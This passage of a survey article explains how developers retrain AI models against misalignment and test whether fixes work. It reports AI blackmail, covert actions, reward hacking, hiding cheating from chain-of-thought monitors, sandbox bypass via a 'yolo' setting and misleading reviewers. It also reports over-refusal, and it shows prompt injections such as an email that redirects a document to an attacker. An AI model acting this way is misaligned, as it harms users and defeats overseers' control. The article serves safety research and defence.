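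These results don't show whether the model has become better at perceiving roles or has memorised more attacks, a distinction Ye and colleagues drew. The trained model did better against fake system messages, but it could have learned what a fake usually looks like. Another approach adds a signal for the hierarchy level to every token, so the label no longer appears only at the edges of a message. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this technique and extends the hierarchy beyond four levels. An attacker who controls only the words can't change the signal, but the model still has to learn to give it more weight than the style of the text.

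### Reasoning from written rules

The instruction hierarchy covers whose instructions a model should follow, but not whether it should help a user who asks how people break into banks. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer such questions by reasoning from written safety rules. In the first stage, a model receives a request and the relevant rules, then writes a chain of thought that applies them, followed by an answer. A judge model selects the good examples, and the developers fine-tune the model on these with the rules removed from the input, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a judge model with access to the rules scores the model's answers.

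In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used the method to train models not to act covertly. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained models remarked more often that they seemed to be in a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

Safety training of this kind is likely to make models refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has had such training, often did so in tests by Ri and colleagues, and the STAR-1 examples seem to have undone part of that training.

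### Showing the reasons for a choice

Anthropic first tried to stop the blackmail by training the model to behave well in situations like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by acting unethically, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to do so. Misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

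They then generated the responses again, with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to think about ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI still declined in every example, but it now usually explained why. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

A dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well as one of 85 million. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the AI has no tools and nothing to gain. The most important step in preparing the data was the last, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes Claude's intended character. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

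The experiment also found that training on scenarios like the tests lowered the blackmail rate but did not reduce misconduct in broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not, though the two models also differ in other ways. Training on a test also makes the test less useful, because a low score is no longer good evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak.

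All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, though OpenAI reports something similar. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour outside the training domains.

### Teaching the specification first

Model Spec Midtraining adds a stage between general training and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic memos, research reports and blog posts that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it, before it trains on any examples of the intended behaviour. Chloe Li and colleagues developed the method in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and The Decoder describes it in *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

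In the simplest experiment, two identical models read different documents about the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. The first model's documents attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the second's attributed them to affordability. Both models then learned the preferences from examples. Afterwards, the first took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in unrelated areas such as art and fashion. The examples fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one each model generalised from.

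The main safety experiment used scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail tests and compared the method with deliberative alignment.

| Model | Misconduct without either method | With deliberative alignment | With Model Spec Midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |

Li's team also found that a specification that only listed rules worked less well than one that also explained them. Models given only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, similar to the excuses in self-jailbreaking. For example, a model might argue that its own deletion was the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent.

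Li's team had not tried their method under reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test set in a fictional shipping world, where a model assigns crews to trade runs. The model can follow a charter with rules about qualifications and fairness, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

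Then they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time. It still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as much as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

The 2% figure makes the method look somewhat weaker than it is. Only the 164 examples distinguished between the two motives. The other 98% of the fine-tuning examples fit both, so they favored neither. Still, developers can't expect to keep every example that conflicts with a specification out of a large training set. Xiao and Aranguri found thousands of pairs in OLMo 2's training data that seem to have rewarded compliance with harmful requests.

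Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following these rules from 19% to 53%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller still when the documents described the rules without showing anyone applying them. These results matter because developers hope the method will cover situations they have no examples for.

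The studies disagree about whether the effects survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In a separate run, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But in the shipping world, the advantage of a model trained on text about the charter fell from 34% to 8% when reinforcement learning replaced fine-tuning. When such a model wrote out its reasoning, it often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear once a model had learned to reason.

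The type of reinforcement learning may explain the disagreement. Anthropic's run used only environments that reward harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents had taught. The tasks in the shipping world rewarded both motives equally. A model that spends most of its later training on coding and mathematics is probably closer to the shipping case. But that case is artificial, and Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once. They also expect the leading developers to have better versions of the method.

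### Asking for the bad behaviour

Some training data contains a bad habit that developers can't remove without losing something useful. Suppose a coding example asks for a function that sorts a list, and its only test checks that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. The answer given in the example is a function that returns 1, 2, 3 for every list. That function passes the test, and a model trained on many such answers learns to cheat by writing code that passes the tests without doing the task.

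Inoculation prompting keeps the answer but changes the instruction to ask for code that passes this one test and fails on every other list. Because the answer now does what the instruction asks, the model can learn to produce it without becoming more inclined to cheat when someone wants a working function. Wichers and colleagues trained models with instructions like this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) and found that the models picked up less of the cheating and still learned the useful skills.

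Anthropic researchers tried the idea with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks that had such loopholes. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research. The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the system prompt permitting the model to exploit the loopholes. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating without permission teaches a model to disregard its users' wishes in general.

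In that experiment, inoculation contained the habit but did not remove it. Developers also have to know about a habit before they can ask for it, and a model that has learned to cheat on request might do so for any user who asks. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 study that applied inoculation during midtraining. Inoculation could influence which habits spread, but the effect depended on details of the training and the context.

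Kutasov and colleagues used the same principle in reverse. They trained a model on exemplary answers preceded by a system message telling it to stop at nothing. This reduced misconduct more than training on the answers without the message. Models seem to learn more from a good answer when the instructions encourage a bad one.

### Rewarding an agent for stopping

After the speedrun incident, OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions, and says the model then stayed aligned over longer runs. It introduced new monitoring and user controls at about the same time, so the training may not be the only cause of the improvement in everyday use. Better memory wouldn't help if a model remembered an instruction but gave finishing the task higher priority.

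OpenAI's plans after the break-in at Hugging Face address other causes. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. Others require agents to stay within their original permissions after they find exposed credentials or meet persuasive agents.

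Rewarding an agent for stopping has a cost much like needless refusal, which a small calculation shows. Suppose an agent earns 1 for solving a task, *r* for stopping on a broken task and nothing otherwise. Let *b* be the probability that the task is broken and *s* the chance of solving it within the rules if it isn't. If the agent never cheats, stopping immediately earns more on average when

*b* × *r* > (1 − *b*) × *s*

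No model had ever solved about 22% of the ExploitGym tasks, so this example sets *b* to 0.22 and *r* to 1. If the agent would solve a sound version of a task 80% of the time, continuing earns an expected reward of 0.62 and stopping earns 0.22, so the agent continues. If it would succeed only 20% of the time, continuing earns 0.16, so the agent learns to stop immediately even though the task is probably sound. Lowering *r* to 0.5 would keep the agent working on these hard tasks, but it would also make stopping less attractive when a task is broken and cheating might earn the full reward. An agent can do better by investigating before it decides whether to stop, because its estimate of *b* improves as it works.

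The training environments that teach distrust require a similar balance. Agents at Hugging Face obeyed messages from other agents that had no authority over them, but OpenAI also wants its agents to cooperate through the official collaboration tool. An agent that learned to distrust every other agent would avoid that failure but be of little use in a team.

### An attacker that trains the defender

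Guo and colleagues kept the attacker model the same throughout training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacker and several defenders together. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, searches for prompt injections. In each scenario, it controls one thing, such as a web page banner, the body of an email or part of a file, and it earns a reward when its text causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task, which discourages them from refusing to work. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

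*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning and used on its browser agent. GPT-Red is much stronger, and OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to order a new item worth more than $100 and sell it for 50 cents too, and it cancelled another customer's order.

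OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered attacks that use a fake chain of thought, much like the imitated reasoning that Ye and colleagues studied. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the model's normal capabilities did not suffer and that it does not refuse legitimate requests more often, but this is the company's assessment of its own model.

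The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training attacks, though in new scenarios. An attacker that learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's defences would probably do better, as the attacker trained against GPT-5-Mini did. At 0.05%, an attacker would still have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,400 independent attempts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited at attacks hidden in images, so training against it probably helps less with those.

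Resisting injected commands is also a different skill from judging what a task permits. OpenAI announced these results on 15 July 2026, two days after the break-in at Hugging Face. About 5% of the agents in that attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that look for the remedy

GPT-Red automates the search for failures, but people still design the training that corrects them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated the design of that training in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. (Anthropic's blog gives the study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) They chose ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. For each failure, they had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct it in a small open model with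 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposes a training method, and writes a short paper about it before testing it. A monitor checks the code. The agent then trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores the model. The agent repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents may not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data.

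The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combine results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another has an average of 26% but a geometric mean of √(0.5 × 0.02), or 10%. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to do well by memorising one test. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to others.

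For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. After about six hours on average, the agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because each human had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. About three quarters of the methods trained the model partly on its own answers, so the model could already produce much of the good behaviour.

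Training reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. On sycophancy, the full system closed only about a quarter of the gap in the runs that Chen and colleagues used to test its parts. The researchers also checked for lost ability in general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, but they rejected a method only if the loss was statistically clear, so smaller losses or losses elsewhere could pass. The check did not cover needless refusals in the main experiments, though they added a test for those when they moved to larger models.

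In a later experiment that was closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had some safety training but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version to an alignment score of 65% with roughly 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This suggests that a small amount of well-chosen data can substantially reduce failures that developers can measure, though the experiment optimised for the same ten failures that the score covers.

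Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), but none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. A monitor can catch such cheating when it breaks a clear rule. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a greater concern about research that has no clear measure of success. In such research, automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, and developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align.

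### Grading the chain of thought

OpenAI's new graders assess how an agent completed a task. The chain of thought is the most convenient place to look, but using it to decide the reward is risky. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model read the chain of thought and lowered the reward when it found an intention to cheat. The model cheated less at first, but with continued training it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The penalty depended on what the second model noticed, so a model that hid its intention to cheat scored as well as one that had none.

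A monitor that reads the chain of thought without affecting the reward doesn't create this pressure. Chen and colleagues used one after each run to find cheating, and METR used the same kind of evidence to reconstruct why agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Another option is for graders to judge only what an agent did, such as which servers it contacted and whether it stopped when a permission ran out. Graders will miss some bad intentions that never led to an action, but the chain of thought will stay more useful to investigators.

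Deliberative alignment follows this rule in its second stage, where the judge that sets the reward doesn't see the chain of thought. But the first stage fine-tunes the model on chains of thought that a judge has approved, so the model could learn to write reasoning that sounds careful without relying on it. In their experiments on explaining ethical choices, Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by switching off the model's separate reasoning, so the reasons they taught were part of the answer the user sees.

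## How can developers tell whether a fix removed the cause?

After retraining a model, developers usually start by rerunning the test it failed. If it now passes, the cause may be gone, or the model may have learned only that particular case, passed by luck, or behaved well because it recognised a test. For example, Anthropic's direct training against blackmail lowered the blackmail rate in its tests but did not reduce misconduct in broader audits. A programmer whose code passes a test it used to fail has better evidence that the cause is gone, because she can usually point to the line she changed and explain why the fault won't recur.

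### What 300 clean runs prove

If *p* is the failure rate and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is again (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

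| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

After 300 runs without a failure, a developer still can't rule out that the model would fail 1,000 times in 100,000 uses, though the true failure rate may be much lower or even zero. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on that rate to about 1.6%.

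Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evaluation Differential* that real test runs are seldom independent. In Larsen's experiments, most prompts got the same verdict on every run, so repeating them added little information. If the 300 runs consist of ten prompts run 30 times each, then in the extreme case, where each prompt either always fails or never does, they give no more information than ten runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 26% instead of 1%. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend calculating the uncertainty from whole tasks and contexts, not from individual answers.

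The bound also applies only to cases like those tested, so if all 300 runs repeat an old incident, they give no bound for a new one.

### OpenAI's replay of its own incidents

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged that all the actions they missed were low in severity.

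It gives three examples of these misses. The model started a second coding agent to reach a command-line tool and used the "yolo" setting, which switches off approval requests and sandboxing. It could have reached the tool without that setting. The safeguards also missed the model searching through other machines and trying to stop every process on one of them. These last two actions did little harm partly because neither fully succeeded, so they are more worrying as evidence about the model's judgement than their results suggest.

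OpenAI doesn't say how many environments it replayed, how many times it ran each one, or what share of the actions the safeguards caught. It acknowledges that a replay may not lead to the same misaligned action, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If nothing bad happens in a replay, it may be because the model didn't attempt the action, not because the safeguards stopped it.

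The replay is also better evidence about the safeguards than about the model. If *a* is the share of runs in which the model attempts something it shouldn't, and *m* is the share of attempts that the safeguards miss, then

share of runs with an undetected attempt = *a* × *m*

Suppose the model attempts a misaligned action in 10% of runs. If better monitoring reduces the share of attempts that go undetected from 80% to 10%, undetected attempts fall from 8% of runs to 1%, although the model misbehaves as often as before. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember instructions, but its account of the replay covers only what the safeguards caught, so readers can't tell from it how much that training helped. The catches suggest that the model was still attempting some misaligned actions.

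Developers can separate changes in the model from the effect of its safeguards by testing the model with the safeguards off, testing the safeguards on recorded violations, and then testing both together. Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026) recommends this because a good monitor can hide that the model has become worse.

OpenAI adds that it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first weeks after it restored access. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work instead of a reconstruction. But OpenAI relies partly on its monitoring to discover such incidents, so it may not know about any that the monitoring missed.

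### How much depends on the reconstruction

If developers replay a failure only a few times, it may not recur even though its cause remains. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, an outside attempt to reproduce the Hugging Face incident, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) simplified four steps of the incident and ran publicly available models through each step 64 times. In the first step, GLM 5.2 left test files in shared infrastructure in 7 of the 64 runs. A developer who replayed that step only ten times would have a 31% chance of seeing no such files, even without a repair.

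Small differences between models and prompts had large effects. In another step, GLM 5.2 reasoned about the other agents in only 2% of runs. GLM 5.3 did so in 92%, and then often shared what it had found with them. In a third, models rarely asked other agents for help until the researchers added a line to the system prompt saying that the model had been trained to collaborate. Slocum and colleagues also simulated the other agents and had to guess what messages the real ones had left. They think this is where their version most likely differs from the real incident.

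A replay needs a control, so developers can run the unrepaired model through the same reconstruction and check that it still fails. If it doesn't, a clean result from the repaired model is very weak evidence that the fix worked.

Developers can also search for the same fault in new situations. Slocum and colleagues gave an auditing model general descriptions of the four behaviours and had it invent scenarios that might produce them. Its scenarios eventually produced all four, but the rarest took far more computing than the others. When a second model reviewed each round and suggested ideas for the next, the computing needed for an 80% chance of producing the rarest behaviour fell by a factor of 2.2. However, the researchers already knew which behaviours to look for, and they point out that standard tests don't measure most of them.

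### A map of the cases

Foretellix (2026), whose business is testing self-driving vehicles, proposes a more systematic method on the blog of its chief technology officer. He helped to invent coverage-driven verification, in which engineers list the conditions that matter, generate random cases for each combination and keep track of the combinations they have tested. For a self-driving car, the conditions might be the manoeuvre, the surrounding traffic and the weather. For an agent with conflicting instructions, he suggests these:

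| What varies | Examples | The speedrun incident |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | the person in charge, a document the task relies on, untrusted text | a document the task relied on |
| Type of conflict | a document requires a step that the user has forbidden | the benchmark required a public submission, and OpenAI wanted results posted only to Slack |
| Reversibility of the action | easy to undo, hard to undo | hard to undo |
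| Position in the task | early, middle, late | probably late, once there was a result to post |

Each combination is called a bucket. The speedrun's bucket also includes a case where an agent must prepare a software release without publishing it, but the project's release instructions end with the command to publish. Testers record whether the agent follows the higher authority, points out the conflict or does neither. If it gets around a restriction, they also record how it does so and whether it mentions it. A separate evaluator should make these judgements, not the monitor that supervises the agent during normal use.

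After finding a bucket of cases that the model handles poorly, developers train it on some cases from that bucket and test it on others, chosen at random, that they kept out of training. If the model does well on the training cases but not on the others, it has learned those cases rather than the rule. Developers also retest the other buckets, because a fix can cause failures elsewhere, and test everything again after any long stage of reinforcement learning.

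The rule of three gives the number of runs this requires. Three sources, four types of conflict, two levels of reversibility and three positions make 72 buckets. Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 300 clean runs per bucket, or 21,600 in total. If developers spread only 300 runs over the whole map, each bucket gets about four, and four clean runs leave an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate. They would have to concentrate their runs on the buckets where a failure would do the most harm or has already occurred.

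### Forty-seven prompts and none

OpenAI's public tests cover its Model Spec unevenly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite of 596 prompts that covers 225 points in the Spec, an average of fewer than three per point. Another OpenAI model graded GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers and rated 87% of them compliant with the Spec.

Foretellix counted 47 prompts for the general rule on authority but none for the clause that decides the speedrun case, which says that users may implicitly delegate authority to tool outputs. The clauses on limiting side effects and on confirming before an irreversible action also have none. The public suite therefore tests the rule on authority mostly where its application is clear.

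The engineer adds that he counted only the public suite and that OpenAI tests agents internally. Guo and Wolfe say the suite covers only text conversations and gives a "low-resolution" view. The gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI never tests these clauses. But its internal tests missed the speedrun failure, and outsiders can't tell whether they now cover that bucket. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how they get their models to follow their specifications and how well they succeed.

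A coverage map contains only the conditions that someone has thought of. Before the Hugging Face incident, a map might have omitted the ways agents could contact each other. Foretellix recommends adding a new condition to the map after an incident and counting every untested bucket as a remaining risk. The engineer acknowledges that he is reasoning by analogy from chips and cars, and that the method is not meant for a model that deliberately tries to defeat the tests.

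### Prompts that everyone knows

Test cases can become unreliable once they are public. In 2024, Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario in which a model under pressure at work can trade on inside information and deceive its managers. Other researchers later wrote 200 versions with the same meaning but different lengths, and ran each 100 times on several models. Claude Sonnet 4 never helped with the trade. Llama 3 helped in more than 85% of runs with the exact published wording, but only 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 helped in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with slightly shorter ones.

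Llama 3 looked much worse on the published wording than on the shorter versions. A developer who trains on a published test would expect the opposite, with the model doing well on the known wording and badly elsewhere. The scenario may have entered the training data as an example of misbehaviour, although Scheurer and colleagues had included a marker to help developers filter it out. Nobody has confirmed that it did, and versions about as long as the original also produced more violations than the shorter ones, so length or detail may explain part of the effect.

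Testing a fix on one famous prompt can make the fix look better or worse than it is. Developers get better evidence by testing many versions of the case, including some they have never published.

### When the model recognises the test

A private test can still look like a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the distortion this can cause as

evaluation differential = *P_T* − *P_D*

where *P_T* is the rate of a behaviour in situations that look like tests and *P_D* is its rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false. (The 20 points are an assumption, not a measurement.) Adding more runs of the same test doesn't help, because a more precise value for *P_T* gives no information about *P_D*.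 Developers have to keep the task the same and vary the signs that it is a test.

Models do pick up on cues that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activations into text. The text contained signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of the cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

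It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous request could make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

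Anthropic tested whether recognising a test affects Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the internal representations linked to that recognition. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while most other results changed little. Anthropic notes that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this in real use.

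Some evidence suggests that models don't simply behave better when they think someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. Only 21 of the 140 measured effects were statistically significant. The paper describes test results as an optimistic estimate of safety in use, but its comparison of the "grader" and "real" introductions doesn't support that as a general rule.

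A model's behavior in a test may depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates cases where a model thinks a test measures its abilities from cases where it thinks the test measures its safety, and links the first to compliance. This fits a run in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, in which GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its abilities and then tried more inventive ways around its restrictions.

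### Making tests harder to recognise

Many developers use automated audits, in which one model invents a scenario and simulates the environment for the model being tested. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditing model draft several versions of each step, and had a copy of the tested model criticise them and choose the most realistic. They then showed the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The changes helped, but the audits were still easy to recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 chose it 6% of the time, up from 1%.

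The more realistic audits found more misconduct in three of the four models and less in GPT-5.5. This doesn't isolate the effect of recognition, because the scenarios also changed. GPT-5.5's misconduct had largely consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer included the blunt provocations that led to them. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when they were obvious, but often went along with them when they were part of routine work. A developer who used only the original audits would have missed this compliance.

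Another approach is to discard runs in which the model seems to suspect a test. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) does this by checking each agent's private notes, but calls the precaution "conservative rather than foolproof" because a model may recognise a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gives a reason for that caution. In six open models, a probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model recognised a test. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The probe may partly detect the format of benchmark questions, so it isn't a reliable measure of recognition either.

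To tell whether a fix removed the cause, developers need to compare the model's failure rates before and after training, both in situations that look like tests and in situations that don't. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time in both kinds of situation before training. If it fails 2% of the time in apparent tests and 18% of the time elsewhere after training, the training has mostly taught it to behave well in tests.

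### Checking what changed inside the model

Ye and colleagues suggest using their role probes to check whether a defence has changed how a model represents roles. If, after training, user-written text still has a high user score when labelled as tool output, the model has probably only memorised more attacks.

Developers would have to fit a new probe to the retrained model, because training can change the direction that the old probe reads. Heidari and colleagues compared the direction for test recognition at several stages in the training of two Olmo models. After the first fine-tuning, its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.72 in one model and 0.83 in the other (1 would mean no change). Later stages hardly changed the direction.

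A better probe score also isn't enough to show that a fix removed the cause, because a model can represent a distinction without using it. Nayan and colleagues rewrote test prompts until models did worse than chance at saying whether they were in a test, yet probes could still tell test prompts from non-test prompts almost perfectly. Developers therefore also need to check that the retrained model resists attacks it has never seen.

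Internal measurements can also show a change that doesn't appear in the chain of thought. The reasoning of Yong and Bach's repaired model often still contained excuses for harmful requests, so a developer who had read only that reasoning might have concluded that the repair had failed.

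## What can be done outside the model when training is not enough?

A retrained model can pass all these checks and still obey a hidden command once in 10,000 attempts. Developers can design the rest of the system so that obeying the command does little harm. They do this by writing rules in ordinary code for decisions the model would otherwise make, such as who may receive a document. The code applies a rule however an attacker phrases the command, so developers don't have to update it for each new attack, which Vassilev advises them to do for guardrails. Any fault in the rule is an implementation bug that a programmer can fix.

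David C recommends this kind of safeguard over merely trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Developers should assume that a prompt injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that 95% is a failing grade in web security.

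### Sending a document with CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". He is not a neutral judge, because CaMeL builds on his 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models.

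*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. A planner model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short Python program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a budget to the address in Bob's latest email. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a sample program for a similar task, and the planner's program might look much like it:

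```
message = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address Bob gives", message, EmailAddress)
budget  = get_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=budget)
```

The planner writes all four lines before the assistant opens the email, so nothing in the email can add a fifth. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But that model has no email tool, and the second line accepts only an email address from it.

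A cleverer attacker changes the data instead of the plan. The hidden sentence now gives Bob's address as mallory@example.com, and the quarantined model returns that address. To deal with this, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels, so the address is still labeled as coming from an email.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that checks the call and the labels on its arguments, then allows or denies the call. Here, the policy might let a document go only to people who already have permission to read it. Mallory doesn't, so the interpreter blocks the last line. The interpreter can also prompt the user to confirm the action, as TechSpot notes.

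The interpreter would also block the email if Bob had really changed his email address. It can check where an address came from and whether its owner may read the budget, but not whether the address is Bob's.

### Results with and without CaMeL

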